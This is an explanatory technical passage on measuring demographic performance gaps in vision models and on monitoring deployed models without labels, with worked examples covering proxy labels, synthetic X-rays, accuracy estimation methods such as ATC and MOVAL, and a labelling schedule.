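When group labels are missing, another model can predict them. *FairLLaVA* reports that, on one large collection of chest X-rays, existing networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.95 and race with an AUC of 0.89. Errors in the predicted groups shrink the measured gap, as wrong image tags do, if they are unrelated to the errors of the model under test, but if the two kinds of error coincide, the measurement can show a gap that does not exist.

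Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have fractures, and a model misses 10% of each group. In both groups, 100 X-rays are blurred, and these account for 60 of the 100 misses. A second model guesses sex correctly on every sharp image but answers "man" for every blurred one. It is right for 95% of people, yet the results by guessed sex are

- guessed men: 1,000 men and 100 women with 160 misses, or 14.5%
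- guessed women: 900 women with 40 misses, or 4.4%.

The audit would show a gap of 10 points against men, although the true gap is zero.

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) recommends trusting a gap measured with guessed labels only if the guesses are accurate and the true gap is small. The second condition is hard to use because the auditor is trying to find out how large the gap is. In the fracture example, both conditions hold, but the measured gap is badly wrong because the guesser and the model fail on the same images.

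*Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) shows that an auditor can still put limits on the true gap without assuming that the errors are independent. Suppose the auditor knows that 100 of the guessed men are women, but not which ones. These women may account for anywhere from none to 100 of the 160 misses. The true miss rate is then 4% to 14% for women and 6% to 16% for men, so the rate for men could be anywhere from 12 points higher than the rate for women to 8 points lower.

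Asking a random sample of people which group they belong to can narrow these limits. It also lets the auditor compare how accurate the group guesses are when the model under test is right and when it is wrong. In the fracture example, the guesses are right for 98% of the detected fractures but only 70% of the missed ones, so the guesses and the model tend to be wrong about the same people.

Tomar found that in 37% of comparisons, hiding group labels changed which method was recommended for reducing a gap, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed the recommendation in 54%. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for reducing gaps and used the true labels to measure the results, so these findings don't show that auditors can do without labels.

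Guessing race or gender from appearance also raises ethical objections. Xiang and colleagues argue that it can entrench stereotypes, harm people when the guess is wrong and undermine the results. Racial categories differ between countries, so a face does not have one correct label. Gustafson and colleagues say a photograph cannot establish someone's gender, so their annotators recorded gender presentation instead.

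The mistakes are also more common for some people than for others. In FHIBE, CLIP often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the gender stereotype, such as those with he/him pronouns and long hair. An audit that relied on CLIP's gender predictions would tend to put these people in the wrong group, and might miss a failure that especially affects them.

One reply is that the alternative may be no audit. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE A Consent Driven Benchmark for AI Fairness Evaluation* describes developers who decide not to check for bias because they lack acceptable data. Another reply is that some failures depend on people's appearance rather than their identity. If a camera records too little detail on dark skin, perceived skin tone is the right property to label, and an annotator can judge it without claiming to know anyone's race.

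These replies support labelling visible properties more than guessing identity. Skin tone is a poor substitute for race or ancestry, and Gustafson and colleagues warn against using it that way. For questions about identity, self-reported labels are much better, although people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. If an auditor has to use guesses, it is safer to publish only group totals, describe the labels as guesses and delete them afterwards.

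### Synthetic patients for very small groups

Some groups have too few images to measure a gap, even when every image is labelled. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generate extra chest X-rays for such groups in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. Their generator, CompDiff, represents age, sex and race separately, so it can combine what it has learned about older patients, women and Asian patients to generate X-rays of older Asian women, even if few training images show them.

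On 51 real images of Asian women aged 60 to 80, a classifier had an AUC of 0.878, averaged over 14 diagnoses. On a separate reference set of 211 real images, its AUC was 0.783, so the small sample probably overstated its performance. On images generated by CompDiff, its AUC was 0.777. Across the nine rarest groups, AUCs measured on CompDiff's images differed from the reference by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for the small real samples. In the nine largest groups, the real samples were closer, with an average difference of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for CompDiff.

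All these results come from one classifier, and another might respond differently to generated images. The reference is also uncertain. Its 95% interval averaged about ±0.05 in the nine rarest groups, which is too wide to confirm that CompDiff's error is as small as 0.023.

The interval around CompDiff's estimate for older Asian women (0.74 to 0.82) is narrower than the one from 51 real images (0.82 to 0.93), partly because Ibrahim and colleagues generated as many images as the reference set contained. The interval also doesn't account for systematic errors by the generator. Generating 10,000 images would make the interval very narrow without making the estimate more accurate.

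CompDiff's synthetic images reproduced AUC better than error rates. On the full test set, they reproduced the AUC for eight shared diagnoses to within 0.010, but the underdiagnosis rate, the share of diseased images that the classifier labels as having no finding, was off by 9.7 percentage points. Synthetic patients can suggest which small groups need more real images, but an error that large could hide or create a gap between groups in missed cases.

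### Estimating gaps from cases without correct answers

Sometimes the auditor knows everyone's group but knows the correct answer for only a few cases. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSME, which combines a small labelled set with many unlabelled cases. It needs several classifiers for the same task, because their scores together give more information about the likely answer than one score does.

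SSME estimates how the classifiers' scores are distributed among ill and healthy people. For an unlabelled person with scores s, the probability of illness is

P(ill | s) = π × f_ill(s)/(π × f_ill(s) + (1 − π) × f_healthy(s)),

where f_ill(s) and f_healthy(s) measure how common these scores are in each class. Suppose 20% of people are ill and a certain pair of scores is six times as common among ill people as among healthy ones. The probability is then 0.2 × 6/(0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) = 60%. The program alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting the distributions, as Domino does with its clusters. It then draws an answer for each unlabelled person, calculates the error measure and averages the results over many draws.

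With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average across five tasks. Its advantage over using the labelled cases alone shrank from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 1.6 with 100.

Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance for separate demographic groups. Compared with using 20 labelled cases alone, SSME reduced the average error in these estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. That test used electronic patient records, and none of the paper's other tasks used images, so SSME's accuracy for vision models is unknown. SSME also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population.

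A more serious risk for fairness audits is that SSME applies the same link between scores and illness to every group. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men all get the same low scores, but 300 of the women and 100 of the men are ill, so the classifiers miss three times as many women as men. SSME would estimate that 20% of people with these scores are ill, assign about 200 cases to each group and report no gap. An auditor can catch this by labelling a random sample from each group and checking whether people with similar scores are equally likely to be ill.

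## Watching a deployed model without new labels

A team that deploys a vision model can record every image, the model's answer and its confidence (the probability it assigns to that answer), but usually not whether the answer was right. New driving footage arrives without boxes drawn around the pedestrians, and a biopsy result may come months after the model has processed the scan.

When labels arrive late, alarms that depend on them also go off late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a tabular-data classifier that gradually got worse. An alarm based on true labels went off soon after the decline began if the labels arrived immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are typical for mental health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation.

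Without labels for new images, a team can check whether the images or the model's outputs have changed (shift detection). It can also try to predict the model's accuracy on those images (label-free performance estimation).

### A change in the images is not a fall in accuracy

A typical shift test compares 200 older images with 200 new ones. It computes a distance between the two groups, usually from the features that a network extracts from each image. It then shuffles all 400 images into two random groups 999 times. If the shuffled groups are almost never as far apart as the real ones, the images have changed.

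A change in a model's features may not affect its output. Suppose a model has three features and computes its score as 2h₁ − h₂. Adding 1 to h₁, 2 to h₂ and 5 to h₃ changes all three features but leaves the score the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind in two chest X-ray classifiers, each of which computes 18 outputs from 1,024 features. No output moved by more than a rounding error, but a monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

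These were changes to the features, not to X-rays, so they prove only that harmless alarms are possible, not that they are common. On 30 artificial image changes, such as blur and rotation, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Real X-rays also changed when COVID-19 emerged, and *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to detect such changes.

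A model can also get worse without any change in its images. If a hospital lowers the threshold at which it calls a heart enlarged, the X-rays and the model's answers stay the same, but more of the answers are wrong. No monitor of images or outputs can detect this. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision (the share of positive answers that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors reliably detected the change. They also occasionally raised alerts before anything had changed, partly because they tested 22 features at every step.

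The best signal to watch depends on the kind of harm. Badea and colleagues tried to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, with less than half the error of a simple guess based on other image changes. For losses in AUC, this shift did worse than the guess, and a feature monitor did best. Both classifiers fell short of the team's own minimum standard, but two better ones showed the same split between harmless feature changes and changes in the outputs.

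### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple accuracy estimate called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier is right on 880 of 1,000 labelled test images. The user sets a confidence threshold that exactly 880 of the 1,000 images exceed, say 0.63. If 820 of 1,000 new, unlabelled images exceed 0.63, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

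The 880 confident images are not the same as the 880 correct ones. The test set might contain

- above the threshold: 840 right and 40 wrong
- below the threshold: 40 right and 80 wrong.

The estimate works because the 40 confident errors cancel the 40 hesitant correct answers. For any batch,

accuracy = share above the threshold − confident errors + hesitant correct answers,

where the last two terms are also shares of the batch. On the test set they are equal by construction, and ATC assumes that they stay equal on new images.

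Confident errors break this assumption. Suppose a town puts up a new kind of sign that the model confidently mistakes for a stop sign. The model now misclassifies 110 of the 820 images above the threshold, and it still classifies 40 of those below it correctly. The true accuracy is 82% − 11% + 4% = 75%, but the estimate stays at 82%.

Garg and colleagues tested several versions of ATC. The best one for ImageNet measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few classes. On natural shifts, such as newer photographs of the same classes, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on average. Estimates that used the model's average confidence as its accuracy were off by 6 points, even after the confidence was adjusted to match accuracy on older images.

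ATC did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a class, such as dog breeds that were missing from the training data. On 17 animal classes, its average error rose from 4.2 points for familiar subtypes to 11.4 for new ones. On 26 object classes, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points. Unfamiliar subtypes are a common cause of model failure, so ATC is less reliable in a situation where a team particularly needs it.

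### Reweighting the labelled images

Importance weighting estimates the error on new images by giving more weight to the labelled images that resemble them:

estimated error = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × eᵢ, with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x).

Here eᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong on labelled image i and 0 otherwise, and w(x) is how much more common images like x are in the new batch than in the old test set.

Suppose 90% of the test images show daytime, with an error rate of 4%, and 10% show night, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 5.6%. If 40% of the new images show night, each labelled night image gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each daytime image a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. The estimated error rate is then 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%.

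This calculation assumes that the relation between image and correct answer has not changed, so a given image is as likely to show a pedestrian as before. The test set must also contain every kind of image in the new batch. If it has no foggy images, for example, reweighting cannot correct for their absence. Large weights also make the estimate noisier. By a standard approximation, 1,000 test images with these weights are only as informative as 500 unweighted ones.

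Estimating how common each kind of image is can be harder for photographs than in this example. Garg and colleagues used a version that groups images by the model's confidence instead of their content. It was off by 6.5 points on the natural ImageNet shifts, while ATC was off by 0.8.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Two different changes can produce the same unlabelled images but different accuracies. Suppose an old test set contains 500 ill and 500 healthy people. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and the model classifies a person as ill whenever it detects a shadow. It is right for 450 ill and 400 healthy people, an accuracy of 85%. Shadows appear on 55% of the old X-rays but 34% of the new ones.

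One explanation is that the illness has become rarer but looks the same as before. If so, 20% of the new patients are ill, because the model would then flag 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% of them. Its accuracy would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%.

Another explanation is that shadows have become rarer but mean the same as before. In the old data, 450 of the 550 people with a shadow were ill (81.8%), and 400 of the 450 without one were healthy (88.9%). The model's accuracy would then be 0.34 × 81.8% + 0.66 × 88.9% = 86.5%.

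The old data and the new images fit both explanations equally well, so we cannot calculate whether accuracy has risen or fallen. If the meaning of a shadow can change in any way, the true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new images can be determined only if the other assumptions fix how likely each label is to be correct for each image.

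A team should therefore write down what it assumes has stayed the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that, for guarantees about individual classes, only labelled examples from the new conditions can supply the missing information when any kind of shift is possible.

### Watching for disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm only when a shift harms the model. D3M gives the model a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores instead of a single set. It can then draw many alternative answers for each image.

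Before deployment, the program measures how often each alternative set of answers disagrees with the model's usual answers on batches of familiar images. It records the highest disagreement rate for each batch. After deployment, it calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure is higher than 90% of the recorded values. For example, if one familiar batch in ten has a rate above 16%, a new batch with a rate of 22% triggers the alarm.

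The table shows how often D3M detected a shift known to lower accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes. Camelyon17 contains slides of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. Detectron is an earlier method based on disagreement.

| Images in the batch | D3M, CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, CIFAR-10.1 | D3M, Camelyon17 | Detectron, Camelyon17 |
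|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 45% | 54% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 74% | 83% | 99% | 96% |

D3M is about as sensitive as Detectron but easier to run, because Detectron needs the original training data and further training during monitoring. However, the evidence that D3M does not raise alarms under harmless shifts comes from hospital records, not images. Nguyen and colleagues also found that D3M's results on small batches were noisier than those of other methods.

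The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for a given image stays the same. Even when this holds, D3M detects some harmful shifts barely more often than it raises false alarms. It also requires training the model with the special final layer, so customers cannot add D3M to a model they access through a web service.

### Testing whether accuracy is still good enough

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a deployed model's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It computes 12 signals from the model's outputs, such as the highest probability and its lead over the second highest. A small classifier, trained on separate labelled images, uses these signals to estimate the probability that each answer is right. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

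The filter returns "suitable" only when there is enough evidence that accuracy has fallen by less than the allowed margin. Suppose estimated accuracy is 88% on the test set and 86% on new images, the margin is 5 points, and the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 1,000 images in each set, the fall could plausibly be as large as 3.8 points, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 100 new images, it could be as large as 6.3 points, so the filter returns "inconclusive".

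Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite photographs, microscope images of cells and online comments. With a margin of zero, the filter never approved a set of satellite photographs on which accuracy was more than 3 points lower than on the test set. That result comes from about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but these experiments recombine 46 sets of photographs and three training runs of one model, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

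The guarantee against false approval holds only if the estimated probabilities are accurate on the new images. To check this, a team can label a small sample of them and correct the margin:

new margin = old margin + overestimate on the test set − overestimate on the new images.

If the filter estimated 86% accuracy but accuracy on the labelled sample is 82%, and the test estimate was exact, the margin shrinks from 5 points to 1. The model then correctly fails the check, because the true fall of 6 points exceeds the original margin. The main experiments did not use this correction, and accuracy measured on a small sample can be several points off.

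### Estimating errors class by class

A single threshold for all classes can work badly when some classes are rare. Models are often too confident when they predict a common class and not confident enough when they predict a rare one. These errors can cancel out in an estimate of overall accuracy, but not in estimates for each class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore built MOVAL, which adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026).

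Suppose a skin classifier is right on 95% of the lesions it calls benign and 60% of those it calls malignant. When MOVAL uses ATC, it sets one confidence threshold that 95% of the "benign" answers exceed and another that 60% of the "malignant" answers exceed. If the new batch contains more "malignant" answers, MOVAL applies the second threshold to more images. It can also adjust confidence in other ways and average several estimates.

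The MOVAL tests used small photographs, skin lesions and MRI scans. For a skin classifier used on seven outside collections, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.9 points on average. The table compares MOVAL's average error, in points, with that of the best earlier method.

| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, image classification | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity, image classification | 19.4 | 15.8 |
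| F1 score, outlining the heart in 2D scans | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| F1 score, outlining organs or lesions in 3D scans | 16.1 | 7.7 |

An error of nearly 16 points makes the sensitivity estimate too rough to reveal most changes in the share of disease cases the model misses. Li and colleagues also averaged different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so a user who applies one combination everywhere may get worse results.

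MOVAL is meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. It assumes that the patient population and the way experts label images have stayed the same. The researchers recommend a manual review or more labels if the estimated performance drops below the acceptable level, if different confidence measures disagree strongly, or if the predicted mix of classes moves far from the original one.

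### Separating new conditions from faulty data

A rise in dark images may mean that more people are driving at night or that a camera has a fault. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) treat these causes separately. They apply the fault to older labelled data, reweight those data to match the new population, and measure the model's performance on the result.

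They tested this only on tables of data, but the idea carries over to images. In the example of day and night driving, suppose a software update also halves the resolution of 30% of the images, which raises the error rate from 4% to 10% by day and from 20% to 40% at night. A team can halve the resolution of a random 30% of its labelled images and give night images more weight. The estimated error rate is

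0.6 × (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10%) + 0.4 × (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%) = 13.9%.

Without the fault, the error rate would be 10.4%, so repairing the software would lower it by 3.5 percentage points. On the old mix of images, with only 10% taken at night, the same repair would seem to lower it by 2.2 points.

Treating a data fault as a real change in the population can give a worse estimate of a model's performance than ignoring the fault. Leest and colleagues tested a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. When customers really became less active, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. When a database fault recorded active customers as inactive, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

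The paper's own method needs a record of which faults occurred. In a 12-week example, it also missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of customers cancelling nearly doubled. The planted faults did not cause that fall, and reweighting the older data did not reproduce it.

### A stable average can hide a failing slice

Failures on a rare slice barely change overall accuracy, both in deployment and on a test set. If 1% of 10,000 monthly images are snowy and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. ATC's accuracy estimate, the share of images above its confidence threshold, varies by about ±0.6 points from month to month by chance, so the drop would not stand out. If the model's confidence on the new errors stays above the threshold, they won't change the estimate at all.

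It therefore helps to run separate alarms for each site, camera and known slice, including groups found by an algorithm. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated several hospitals sharing one model. Monitors for individual hospitals detected shifts better than one monitor for the pooled outputs, though the F1 score for detection improved by only 1.4% to 10.3%. PACS-AI, the hospital platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), tracks performance gaps after deployment and reports each model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how the image was taken.

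Separate alarms have limits too. With 100 snowy images a month, the share above a threshold varies by about ±6 percentage points by chance. More alarms mean more false ones. A slice nobody has thought of has no alarm of its own, so some images have to be chosen for labelling at random.

### A schedule for labelling

A monitoring plan can combine cheap alarms with a modest number of labels.

1. **Every day or week, run automatic alarms.** They should cover image properties such as size and brightness, the features, the mix of answers and the confidence, for each site and slice.
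2. **Every month, label a random sample.** Every image should have the same chance of selection, including those on which the model is confident, because confident errors are the ones that automatic estimates miss.
3. **Every month, label a few images from each important slice.** A random sample of 300 would contain only about three snowy images.
4. **After an alarm, label extra images from the affected site or slice.** If the model is still accurate there, the team can look for a harmless cause, such as a new image format. If it isn't, people can review its answers until someone has fixed the problem.

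The size of the random sample depends on the fall that the team wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

labels. For a five-point fall from 88% to 83%, this gives (0.85/0.05)², or about 290. In practice, the team could label 300 images a month and raise an alarm at 46 or more errors, where it would normally expect 36.

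This treats the original 88% as exact, which is reasonable if it comes from 10,000 test images. Comparing one month's sample with another's would take about 610 labels in each. SSME, the method by Shanmugam and colleagues that combines labelled and unlabelled cases, might reduce the number of labels needed if the team has several classifiers for the same task.

A monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces that chance to 11% but increases the sample size needed from 290 to about 460. Waiting for a second month's sample also helps, because if a five-point fall lasts, two monthly samples of 300 have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

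Slices need fewer labels if the team looks only for large failures. Say the model is normally right on 88% of the images in a slice. If the team labels 30 of those images and raises an alarm at eight or more errors, it has about an 80% chance of catching a fall in accuracy to 68%. Checking ten slices this way would add 300 labels a month.

The team should keep the extra labels from alarms out of the overall accuracy figure because, like the images from an AdaVision session, they come from a search for errors.
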